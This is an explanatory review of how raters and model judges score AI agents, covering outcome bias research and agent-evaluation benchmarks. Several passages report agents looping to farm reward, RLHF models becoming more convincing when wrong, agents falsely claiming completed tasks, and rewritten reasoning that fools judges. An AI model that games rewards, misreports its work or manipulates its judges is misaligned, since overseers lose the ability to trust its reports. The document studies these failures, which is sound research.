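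Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model depends on raters being able to recognise good play. They designed the delivery game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best move from most squares was hard to work out, which makes it a fairly demanding test. Their participants had also learned the rules, driven the van and passed a quiz. A contractor with brief instructions and a two-second clip may know much less. Raters who know less about what makes an action good have to rely more on signs of competence such as directness and smoothness, which are also signs of purpose.

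A developer could test this by showing two groups the brick road and the detour, and telling only one group the prices. If the informed group preferred the detour, the original preference came from ignorance of the task. If it still preferred the brick road, people would be favouring the purposeful van even though they knew it had chosen worse.

### When the program misreads the trainer

MacGlashan and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew exactly what the trainer meant. An agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid to a goal worth 5 points without touching a row of bad squares directly in its way. They tested three learning programs with three kinds of feedback each. Q-learning, a standard method that adds up future rewards, treats feedback as one of those rewards. TAMER treats it as a judgment of the action, and COACH treats it as a judgment of how the action compares with the agent's usual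 behaviour.

| What the feedback meant | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results: points at the goal, penalties for bad squares | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor, unless feedback also reached earlier actions |
| Correctness: a point for each right move | Looped to avoid finishing | Best | Nearly as good |
| Improvement: better or worse than usual | Slow, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

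Simple arithmetic reproduces the loops in the second row. The safe route takes nine moves. With 1 point for each correct move, 5 for reaching the goal, and the team's slight discount on later rewards, it is worth 12 or 13 points. An agent that steps back and forth forever earns a point every second move, or about 50 points in total with the same discount. The agent therefore learns to keep looping instead of reaching the goal, even though the trainer rewarded only correct moves.

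Misreading feedback can also make praise act as punishment. In a trial with a real wheeled robot, one of the researchers used TAMER to teach it to stay put when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed. The researcher rewarded it once, and it drove forward. TAMER had come to predict a large reward for staying, so a single small one lowered its estimate. For example, if TAMER predicted 5 points for staying and 4 for driving, a 1-point reward that moved the first estimate halfway to 1 would lower it to 3, and the robot would drive. Under COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely. COACH taught the same robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, though the trainer was a researcher who knew how the method worked.

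Reward models trained on clips face the same risk, because the usual method assumes that raters judge by summed reward. Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 that if raters judge by regret instead, the model learns the *optimal* advantage function, which compares each action with the best one available. The agent then treats these values as rewards. On an ordinary road without coins, a step towards the destination gets 0 and a step away gets −2, because the van loses a point for that step and another for the one that undoes it. An agent that adds up these values still does best by heading straight for the destination, which helps explain why training often works despite the wrong assumption.

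The comparisons don't fix the zero point, however. Suppose the learned values all come out 1.5 points too high. A step forward earns 1.5 and a step back loses only 0.5, so each forward-and-back pair gains a point. Finishing a four-square trip earns 6 points, which the van can beat by going back and forth seven times. The raters judged every move correctly, and the error comes entirely from how the program used their answers.

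The opposite mistake, in which the developer treats judgements of results as judgements of the decision, also does harm. A gamble that wins 1 point 90% of the time and loses 20 points otherwise loses 1.1 points on average. But raters who judge by results and see one outcome per clip will prefer it to doing nothing in 90% of pairs. The developer would then calculate from the Bradley–Terry formula that the gamble is about 2.2 points better than doing nothing, and an agent trained on that estimate will gamble every time.

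### Telling raters which judgement to make

A developer can ask raters to judge in a particular way instead of guessing how they judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in 2025. They tried to change how people turned their values into a choice between clips, not the values themselves.

First, they displayed each clip's summed reward or regret next to it, and people followed whichever measure they saw quite closely. This is a proof of concept, since a developer who can calculate those numbers already knows the reward and doesn't need raters. Second, they taught people to apply one measure or the other without seeing the numbers, which also worked well for both measures. Third, they changed only the wording of the question, which had significant effects only for some measures in some settings.

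Training people is the most promising of these for practical use, but it may not carry over to new tasks. When the team taught people a measure in one game and asked them to apply it in another, the participants did not follow one of the measures at all. The team suspects the procedure was too tiring. Working out regret in an unfamiliar game is hard because the rater has to find the best move before judging the one in the clip.

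Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also separate regret from a third measure, the change in expected return, which counts the points in the clip plus any improvement in the van's prospects, including improvements due to luck. They illustrate the difference with tunnels that send a vehicle to a random exit, one of which has a sheep on it. Suppose a van is 20 squares from its destination, and driving there is worth 31 points. A tunnel has three equally likely exits. Two are next to the destination, which makes the trip worth 49 points, and at the third the van hits the sheep and loses 50. Entering the tunnel is worth 16 points on average, so it is a bad decision with a regret of 15. But if the van comes out next to the destination, its expected return rises by 18.

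A rater who judges decisions will prefer the clip with no regret, in which the van drives one square along the road, while a rater who judges results will prefer the lucky van by a wide margin. Both vans are plainly trying to make the delivery, so neither preference can be explained by one van seeming more willing to deliver.

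## Judging people and machines by results

Many people would probably prefer the lucky van, even if they knew that entering the tunnel was a bad bet. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*, the tendency to rate the same decision higher when it turns out well than when it turns out badly, even though nobody could have known the result in advance. Experiments on outcome bias are the best evidence against the idea that raters reward apparent intent, because the ratings change even though the intent stays the same.

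### One operation with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to evaluate a series of medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate, and the operation succeeds in one version of the case and kills the man in the other. Students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and the instructions reminded them to judge the thinking behind the decision.

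On average, participants rated the physician's decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the gap was 0.70 points.

Sometimes it is reasonable to judge a decision by its result. If all you know about a bridge is that it fell down, you may fairly suspect that the engineers chose badly. Baron and Hershey tried to keep students from using the result as a clue in this way by telling them everything the physician knew, including the odds. In a later experiment they used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, which leave even less room for hidden information. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the decision to take the safe $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost,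 but only 9.3 if it would have won.

Baron and Hershey asked eight students from the first experiment whether results should count in their judgments. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the results, but all four had shown the bias in their ratings.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). When the patient made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). By convention, a d above 0.8 is a large effect. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only recorded replication and classifies it as successful.

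Most of these participants thought that results *should* count, unlike the students of 1988. Only 44 said results should not count, and even they gave the success a higher score (1.71 against 0.96). Developers who want raters to judge decisions may therefore first have to persuade them that luck is irrelevant. Aiyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions beforehand reduced the bias.

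The physician is trying to help and makes the same choice in both versions, so the intention account and the decision account both predict equal ratings. Neither can fully explain why the ratings were higher when the operation succeeded. Results alone don't explain the ratings either, since in the replication the decision still scored above zero when the operation failed. We can't tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them, because neither study included a version that left out the result.

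### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Cushman (2008) found in *Crime and punishment* that the weight people give to results depends on what they are asked to judge. In one story, Jenny is welding metal that her partner in a sculpture class is holding. Cushman varied whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will burn it, and whether the partner suffers a burn or happens to let go in time. Cushman used all eight combinations of these factors, wrote seven more stories on the same plan, and gave each question to a different group of 160 people. The table shows how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained.

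| Question | What the person believed | What the person wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

In Cushman's experiment, people thought a failed attempt to burn someone was nearly as wrong as a successful one, but they punished it less. Even for punishment, beliefs and desires together explained more than three times as much as the harm did. This is evidence that results matter for some questions, but that intentions usually matter more. However, the participants were told exactly what Jenny wanted, while a rater has to guess what a robot is trying to do.

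Results may affect judgments partly because people infer carelessness from them. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review research in which people who read about a severe accident inferred that the person had been more negligent. But bad results also increased punishment directly, even after researchers controlled for perceived negligence.

Kupfer and colleagues also report that praise depends less on intent than blame does. People blame someone much less for a harm the person couldn't control, but they don't reduce their praise in the same way for a lucky benefit. Choosing the better of two clips is usually closer to praising than to blaming, so an agent that succeeds by accident may get much of the credit. But judgements of character depend heavily on motives, so a rater who is asked whether an agent is trustworthy may give more weight to its motives than one who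 is asked whether it did well.

### Paying for the roll of a die

These studies used written stories, but *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) used real money. The first player divides $10 by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. One die usually gives the first player everything, another usually splits the money evenly, and the third usually gives everything to the second player. The choice of die shows what the first player wanted, but any of the dice can produce any of the three results. The second player can then add up to $9 to the first player's money or take up to $9 away, at no personal cost.

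Of the 30 second players, 11 responded only to how the money was split, 14 responded to both the split and the choice of die, and none responded only to the die. The other five added $9 whatever happened. On average, a selfish split cost the first player $4.29 compared with an even one, while choosing the selfish die cost only $1.47. The adjustments therefore left someone who chose the fair die but rolled a selfish split $2.82 worse off than someone who chose the selfish die but rolled an even split.

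These figures don't apply directly to raters, because the second players had a stake in the money. Cushman and colleagues also ran a version in which the first player had no choice of die and rolled one with equal chances of each result. A selfish split still cost the first player $2.17, and a split that gave everything to the second player still earned $2.53. Second players apparently wanted to make the shares more equal, which explains about half the penalty for selfish splits and all of the reward for generous ones. The other half of the penalty, $2.12, appeared only when the first player had chosen a die. A rater has no share to even out, so $2.12 is the better figure to compare with the $1.47 for choosing selfishly. On that comparison, results still count for more than intentions, but not by much.

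The game also can't separate the intention account from the decision account, because choosing the fair die both shows a kind intention and is a fair decision.

### Rewarding a partner or choosing one

In *To Punish or to Leave*, Martin and Cushman (2015) changed what the second player could do. The stake was now $4, and the first player chose between a die that gave an even split two times out of three and one that gave a selfish split two times out of three. In one condition, 31 second players could add or take away up to $2. Fourteen responded to the choice of die and 14 to the result; some of these responded to both, and 12 players responded to neither. In the other condition, 31 second players decided whether to play the next round with the same partner or a new one. Twenty-four responded to the choice of die and eight to the result.

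Martin and Cushman argue that the two responses differ because they have different purposes. Punishing an accident can teach someone to be more careful. Choosing a partner, however, means predicting what they will do next, and their choice of die predicts this better than the result of one roll.

Human ratings of AI agents serve both purposes. In training, preferring a clip acts as a reward. A developer may also use ratings to choose which finished agent to release, which is more like choosing a partner. If people carry over their habits from the dice game, they should give results more weight when training an agent than when choosing one to release, even when they watch the same recordings.

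The result in the dice game, however, was pure luck once the first player had chosen, so an even split was not evidence about the person who rolled the die. A robot that puts a bottle in the trash has shown that it can do so. When people bet on such a robot's next attempt, its earlier success mattered most, even though a bet is also a prediction. People choosing an agent for future work may therefore go by results too, as long as the results seem to reflect skill.

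### A politician and an algorithm face a tsunami

Participants in these experiments judged other people. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) directly compared judgements of people and machines in dozens of experiments with 5,904 participants in the United States. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that a person acted in one and a machine in the other, and each participant saw only one version of a scenario.

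In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success, or save half the town for certain. When the attempt to save everyone failed, participants liked the politician more than the algorithm and thought the politician's decision more moral, though they saw both actions as equally intentional. When the attempt succeeded, they again rated the politician more highly. When the politician or algorithm chose the safe option, participants rated the two about the same.

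Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people gave the politician credit for trying to do the right thing, but saw the algorithm as a defective system. If so, an AI agent that tries and visibly fails may get less sympathy than a person would. This explanation fits the successful case less well, because the algorithm saved the whole town and still got less credit than the politician. People may also have been reluctant to let a machine take risks with people's lives.

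To look for a pattern across scenarios, the team modelled how wrong an action seemed (W) from how harmful (H) and how intentional (I) participants thought it was, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$W = B_1 H + B_2 I + B_3 H I$$

The full model also has a term for how harshly each participant judged in general. In one version, the weights for judgments of machines are 0.345 for harm, −0.168 for intention and 0.303 for the two combined. For judgments of people, they are 0.182, −0.163 and 0.513.

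When an action is a complete accident (I = 0), going from no harm to the greatest harm makes people judge it 0.345 points more wrong if a machine did it, but only 0.182 if a person did. When the action is fully intentional, the same change adds about 0.65 for a machine and 0.70 for a person. So people are much harder on machines than on humans for accidental harm, but about equally hard on both when the harm seems deliberate. Hidalgo and colleagues sum this up as the principle that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

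The principle is stronger than the evidence supports. Intention on its own explained at most 2% of the variation in judgements of either people or machines, while harm on its own explained more than 40% for both. Intention mattered mainly by making harm seem worse, and it did this for machines too, though less. Hidalgo and colleagues call their summary a simplification. In *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, a Scientific American article for a general audience, Hidalgo goes further and describes intent as irrelevant to how people judge machines, which the model does not support.

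This also looks inconsistent with Cushman's finding that harm explained only 3% of the variation in judgements of wrongness. The results probably differ because Cushman changed the outcome within one story, while Hidalgo and colleagues compared different stories, from a badly timed announcement during a national anthem to a devastated town. More harmful stories often also involve more serious choices.

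Another weakness is that participants rated harm and intention themselves after reading the story. Someone who already disapproved of the algorithm might have rated its action as more harmful for that reason. Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call their approach a "heroic assumption". All of the participants also read about machines instead of watching them, so they saw no movement that could make a machine seem to be trying.

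### Machines that seem able to plan

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) repeated the comparison in the United Kingdom, with 625 valid responses. Participants read nine scenarios about Alice, who was either a person or a machine. Some descriptions presented the machine as able to plan and act, and some as able to feel. The difference in how participants judged people and machines appeared again, but most effects were smaller than in the American study.

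Describing the machine as able to plan and act made people judge it more as they judged a person. Describing it as able to feel had no consistent effect. For a serious accident, with harm at 0.8 and intention at 0.1, the team's equations predict a wrongness of 0.52 for a machine with little ability to plan, 0.42 for one with more, and 0.38 for a person.

So people may judge machines less by results as the machines come to look more capable. A rater may forgive an accident more readily in an agent that seems to plan than in a simple robot arm. However, Zhang and colleagues changed only a few words in a description, and they asked about wrongness, which developers rarely ask raters to judge.

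### Infants and failed helpers

Research on infants seemed for a time to show that people value good intentions before they can talk. In the usual display, a shape with eyes tries twice to climb a steep hill and fails both times. One character then pushes it up, and another pushes it down. *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Hamlin and colleagues, reported that infants in their first year preferred the helper.

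In *Failed attempts to help and harm*, Hamlin (2013) tested how infants responded to characters that tried and failed either to help or to get in the way. Eight-month-olds were more likely to reach for the one that had tried to help, but five-month-olds showed no such preference. The older infants apparently judged the characters more by what they attempted than by the result.

That conclusion is now much less secure. *Infants social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports that a large replication of the 2007 experiment across many laboratories did not find the basic preference for helpers, and other large studies have also failed to find it. If infants do not reliably prefer a helper who succeeds, evidence that they prefer one who fails is hard to rely on. Meltzoff's study is better evidence that young children understand failed attempts, but the toddlers in it had no reason to say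 whether they liked those attempts. Even if Hamlin's result is right, reaching for a character is more like choosing a partner than scoring a performance, so it would tell us little about ratings of how well an agent did.

### Which conditions apply to raters of AI agents

Whether people judge more by results or by apparent intent seems to depend on several conditions, and raters of AI agents meet some of them only part of the time.

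| Condition | Likely effect on ratings | Does it apply to raters of AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| The result is plain to see | Results count for more | Often in whole episodes, seldom in clips of a second or two |
| The judge is rewarding or punishing | Results and intent both count | Yes in effect, though raters may not think of it that way |
| The judge is choosing someone for next time | Intent counts for more, unless the result shows skill | When ratings decide which agent to release |
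| The judge is assessing character | Intent counts for more | Only if the question is about something like trustworthiness |
| The judge is assessing a decision | Results still count, even when they are luck | When raters have to judge the agent's choices |
| The judge sees the same decision end both well and badly | Results may count for less | Rarely |

Whether raters can see the outcome probably matters most. In every study of adults in this section, participants knew the result because the researchers specified it. A rater who sees only two seconds of a robot reaching towards a block has to guess how the attempt will end. When raters can see the ending, the evidence suggests that a failed attempt will lose a good deal of credit.

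Raters who care about results are also easier to fool with a fake result. If raters gave no credit for success, the robot hand that hovered in front of the ball would not have been rated higher for seeming to hold it. Outcome bias therefore protects a developer from agents that only appear to try, but agents that falsely appear to succeed can still earn high ratings.

The effect of outcomes is less clear when raters compare two recordings side by side. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, the same students saw both endings. They rated the success higher in 44.3% of pairs, the failure higher in 9.3%, and the two equally in 46.4%. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier rating. If they had been choosing between clips instead, and each tie counted as half a vote for each side, the success would have received 67.5% of the votes. A reward model using the Bradley–Terry formula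 would then score the success about 0.7 points higher, purely because of luck.

The effect was larger in the replication, where each person saw one ending, perhaps because people who see both endings notice that the decision was the same and try to be consistent. But the two studies differed in other ways, and Aiyer and colleagues point out that some similar biases are stronger when the same people see both versions. The 1988 questionnaire also spread the matching cases as far apart as possible, unlike two clips on one screen. Raters of AI agents seldom get the chance to be consistent anyway, because two clips rarely show the same choice with different luck.

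People probably give more weight to a visible result when they are rushed. Kupfer and colleagues report that people who are distracted or short of time tend to rely on what they can observe. They can still tell an accident from a deliberate act, but they judge the accident more harshly than usual. A contractor who spends only a few seconds on each comparison and sees a robot drop a cup may mark the robot down without considering whether someone bumped its arm.

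## Judging recent agents from screens, videos and stated reasoning

Developers often use an AI model as the rater because human raters are slow and training an agent can take millions of judgements. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), labelling 1,019 recordings of agents using computers took about 800 hours of human work. Unlike a robot arm or an Atari player, many recent agents write down what they are doing and announce when they have finished, so a rater can judge them by what they did or by what they wrote about it.

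### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip, affects written answers. The researchers trained two models, both much smaller than today's. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs.

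The team trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other imitated the general preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so it rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which was close to how students had checked programs in a pilot study.

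People then judged work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
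|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models got hardly any better at the tasks. The last two columns cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the increase. The raters didn't get lazier either, since the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

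The mistaken-result account fits these ratings well. Raters were paid to find the right answer. A model that argues for an answer looks like it is trying both before and after training, so credit for trying would not explain the difference between the ratings. The time limits probably made the problem worse, though many real ratings are just as hurried.

Later studies examine agents that carry out a task and then report on it. *AppWorld* is a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, with a database that records what happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, among agents that announce when they are done, 75.8% of failures on AppWorld were false successes, in which the agent reported completion but the database showed otherwise. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), coding agents failed 45 times and wrote a final report in 35 of those cases. In all 35 reports, the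 agent said it had verified every requirement.

These figures count false claims, not how many raters believed them. They also don't show that the agents intended to deceive. The coding agents never saw the test they had to pass, so they had to invent their own checks, which could be wrong. In three cases the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed it on something other than the work it was submitting, such as a defect in its own testing setup.

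According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, model judges tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent finished. But in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a model judge that could read the agents' actions generally caught false claims. In one run, an agent added two flights to the user's calendar and told the user that the booking was complete, although it had never confirmed the booking. A rater who checked only the calendar would have seen both flights and had no sign that the booking might not exist.

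### Unfinished tasks on a computer

A computer-using agent works on websites or in ordinary software by clicking, typing and sometimes running commands. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 recordings of web agents as successes or failures, then tested 12 model judges against those labels. No judge reached 70% *precision*, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. In one failed run, the user had asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart but didn't buy it, and the judge wrote that the agent had completed the purchase.

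Newer models are better judges. Sun and colleagues used their own recordings, 57% of which showed failures, to test 27 of these models. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time and accepted about 11% of failed runs, while the most lenient accepted more than half. Accepting an unfinished task was every judge's most common error and accounted for two thirds of all errors.

The judges did much worse on a set of 284 hard recordings, most of them ones that had divided the human labellers. Here the best judge was right 69.7% of the time. A judge that rejected everything would have done about as well, because 70% of these runs had failed. (Models released since then may do better.)

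Accepting 11% of failures sounds tolerable, but it matters a great deal if the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose the agent succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts, and the judge accepts a share *a* of the successes and a share *b* of the failures. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}$$

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1% of successes and 11.1% of failures. If an agent succeeds half the time, 89% of the runs this judge accepts are successes. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, only 48% are, so just over half of the rewards go to failures. These figures hold only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and a weak agent's failures may be easier to spot.

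Raters also accept unfinished tasks as successes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked hired raters to judge 106 recordings of a web agent. After seeing the verdict and reasoning of an AI system, the Universal Verifier, the raters changed 16.6% of their judgements about the outcome. Nearly all the changes were from success to failure, after the system had identified a failure the raters had missed. Some raters may have deferred to the system, but it evidently also drew their attention to real omissions.

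Even expert labels are open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' experts had labelled successes, and concluded that eight were failures. Rosset's team used its own guidelines, so the disagreement may partly be about what counts as success.

### Good work without a result

If a web agent finds the right product but the shop demands a login the agent doesn't have, a rater has to decide whether to give any credit. The Universal Verifier gives two scores. The *outcome* score is a yes or no to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The *process* score is the share of available points that the agent earns on a list of requirements, and it doesn't penalise the agent for obstacles outside its control:

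$$\text{process score} = \frac{\text{points earned on the requirements that apply}}{\text{points available on them}}$$

An agent that does everything right until a login page blocks it gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. This is close to the distinction between a good decision and a good result. An agent loses process points if it gives up after one failed attempt, so the process score also rewards some persistence.

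On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded 63.5% of the time by the process standard and 39.9% by the outcome standard. So at least 23% of its runs must have met the process standard but not the outcome standard.

People seem to find an agent's process harder to judge than its outcome. Rosset and colleagues measured agreement between human raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was between 0.53 and 0.57 for outcomes and between 0.36 and 0.45 for process. A developer who asks raters to judge process may thus get a fairer but noisier signal.

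The labels in *OSReward* combine the two standards. Its human labellers had to fail any run in which the agent gave an answer without obtaining or checking it on the computer, even if the answer was correct. A judge that accepts a correct guess makes an error under this rule, so some of the false successes in that study may be correct guesses.

### The agent's own account

To find out what judges rely on, Sun and colleagues removed or changed parts of the recordings. Choosing different screenshots changed average accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the agent's written reasoning lowered it by 1.8 points, and removing both the reasoning and the text of the agent's actions lowered it by 7.2. The judges evidently relied heavily on text. This may be reasonable, because the record of an agent's actions includes what it typed into a form, which the last few screenshots may not show. If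 the written reasoning had mostly misled the judges, removing it should have made them more accurate.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests more directly how the agent's account influences judges. The researchers took 800 recordings of web agents and had a model rewrite the agents' reasoning, leaving every action and screen unchanged. When the new reasoning misrepresented what had happened, model judges accepted more of the failed runs. The size of the effect varied between judges, and those that did well on ordinary recordings were not always resistant to the false reasoning.

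In some explanations, the judges gave the agent credit for effort or intent when it had not delivered what the user asked for. This is the closest these studies come to showing a model judge that rewards apparent intent, because the agent's behaviour was the same in both versions. In other explanations, the judges accepted a false statement about the result, which fits the mistaken-result account. The experiment didn't measure how often agents misdescribe their work unprompted. But an agent trained by such a judge would gain from describing a failed run in flattering terms, which is a form of the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues defined.

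### Robots that nearly finish

Robot videos usually come without commentary. Developers increasingly give the video and the instruction to a vision-language model, which can read images and text, and ask whether the robot succeeded or how far it got. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, most of them recordings of real robot arms. Three quarters of the failures were not staged.

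The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes a model accepts and the share of failures it rejects, so guessing scores 0.5. Models did well when they could judge the outcome by which object had moved. They did little better than guessing when success depended on whether two things had made contact, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks.

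One failed attempt closely resembles the case of the 2017 robot hand. A gripper was supposed to pick up some grapes but never closed. From one camera the grapes seemed to be between its jaws, while two other cameras showed them still on the table. The model Gemma 4 31B received all three views but did not reconcile them, and answered that the robot had succeeded. A second camera might have helped OpenAI's raters, but two extra views did not prevent this model's error.

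Navasardyan and colleagues write that the judge seems to score the approach instead of the outcome. For example, it counted a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. They base this on an informal look at a small share of the errors, mostly from Gemma, and warn that it isn't statistical evidence. In these errors, the model's output often described a specific detail as uncertain and then resolved it in the robot's favour.

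*RoboReward* (2026) describes a similar near miss. A robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel, and the video ended with the monkey held above the towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, gave the attempt five out of five. The same model gave two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed, so it doesn't always score attempts too high.

If a robot can get full marks for holding the monkey over the towel, it gains nothing by letting go and risking a drop in the wrong place. The model also made scoring errors during reinforcement learning on real robots. Those errors alone don't show that a robot learned to exploit them, but Cabi and colleagues' robot arm did find behaviour that its reward model wrongly scored highly until people labelled the new recordings.

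### Do model judges see goals in motion?

A model that counts a half-turned bolt as inserted behaves a little like a person who sees a dart as hunting a disc. The causes may differ, so some researchers have given models the tests that psychologists use on people.

*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) uses the Frith–Happé animations, short films of moving triangles in the tradition of Heider and Simmel. It measures how much intention a model attributes to the triangles and how well its description fits the film. A second task tests whether the model can set aside what it sees when dealing with a partner who sees less.

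*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) uses the Woodward task, in which an agent repeatedly goes to one of two objects, which then swap places. People expect a living agent to follow its preferred object to the new position. They don't expect this of a lifeless agent, which they think is somewhat more likely to repeat its old path. The task tests whether a model observing the agent makes the same distinction. Moving the coin in CoinRun worked in much the same way, but it tested the agent's own goal.

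*Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* reports results from more than 300 small experiments, in which the models were good at recognising intentions but poor at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position. A judge with these abilities could recognise that a gripper is reaching for the grapes but struggle to combine three camera views. This would fit Gemma's error, although photographs of everyday situations differ a lot from videos of robot arms.

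A model can recognise an intention without rewarding it. It may also describe triangles the way people do because it has learned from human descriptions of similar films, in which case its answers are weak evidence of how it scores a robot. A model judge can also be lenient for reasons unrelated to motion, as the computer-using agents show.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by showing a judge a video in which a robot reaches for some grapes and misses, then asking whether the robot put the grapes in the box and whether it knocked the box over. The correct answer to both questions is no. A judge that answers yes to both just tends to say yes. A judge that answers yes only to the first may be inferring the result from the robot's apparent goal. If it still answers yes to the first question when an arm drifts aimlessly past the grapes, the instruction alone may have led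 it to expect that result.

### Checking the final state

The most direct remedy is to check what the agent left behind. Many benchmarks do this with a task-specific script, such as one that checks whether a file contains the right text. The scripts that Lù and colleagues examined had a precision of 83.8%, well above any model judge in their study, but they passed only 55.9% of real successes. One script rejected a correct answer about a national park because the agent had written a full sentence instead of the park's name.

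*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) found the same pattern in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. A manual check of every run that the scripts had passed found no false successes. But among the runs the scripts had failed, two annotators agreed that 34 had succeeded. How purposeful an agent looks doesn't affect a script's result, but a script may reject a good outcome that its programmer didn't foresee.

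A model judge with access to the computer is more flexible. In one case from *VeriCUA* (2026), the user wanted one video and the agent recorded three. Two other judges accepted the run, but the judge with access found the extra clips in the device's media store. In another case, the other judges rejected a music queue that the app's database showed to be correct. We can't tell from these two examples how often such checks help.

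*StateAct* (2026) uses this check and also hides the agent's commentary. When the agent says it has finished, a separate checker receives only the original task and access to the machine. The checker must find the file or record the user asked the agent to change, and it doesn't accept evidence from side files the agent made. If something is missing, the agent has up to three chances to fix it.

The final state doesn't always show whether an agent completed its task. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of confirmation bias in judges that can inspect an agent's work, instructs those judges that passing tests don't prove a task complete, because the tests may be too weak or may miss what the user wanted.

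Checking a robot's last camera images again can reveal that a task failed. *RUIBench* (2026) tests general coding agents that control robots. When the agents wrongly claimed to have finished, a new judge that saw only the final images they had already received recognised 70.2% of the failures for Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.9% for OpenAI's Codex. The agents had made most of these claims without taking another look. Telling them which individual actions had failed helped less, lowering the share of failed attempts that ended in a claim of completion from 87.5% to 81.2%.

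### How the remedies compare

The Universal Verifier works from screenshots but searches the whole recording for the ones relevant to each requirement. It accepted 1% of failed runs in one set of recordings and 8% in another, while an older judge, WebJudge, accepted 22% and 40%. But the Universal Verifier also rejected about a third of the successful runs in each set.

Part of such an improvement can come from strictness alone. When Rosset and colleagues gave another older judge, WebVoyager's, a newer model, it accepted 10% of failures on the first set, down from 45%, but rejected 44% of successes, up from 24%. *VLAW* (2026) deliberately makes a judge of robot attempts stricter. Its reward model accepted too many failures when it had to answer yes or no, so the researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false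 successes, but a stricter threshold rejects at least as many real successes as a looser one, and possibly more.

| Remedy | Measured benefit | Cost or limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts that check the final state | 83.8% precision, against less than 70% for model judges | Missed 44% of real successes | Lù and colleagues |
| Screenshots matched to each requirement | Accepted 1% and 8% of failures | Rejected about a third of successes | Rosset and colleagues |
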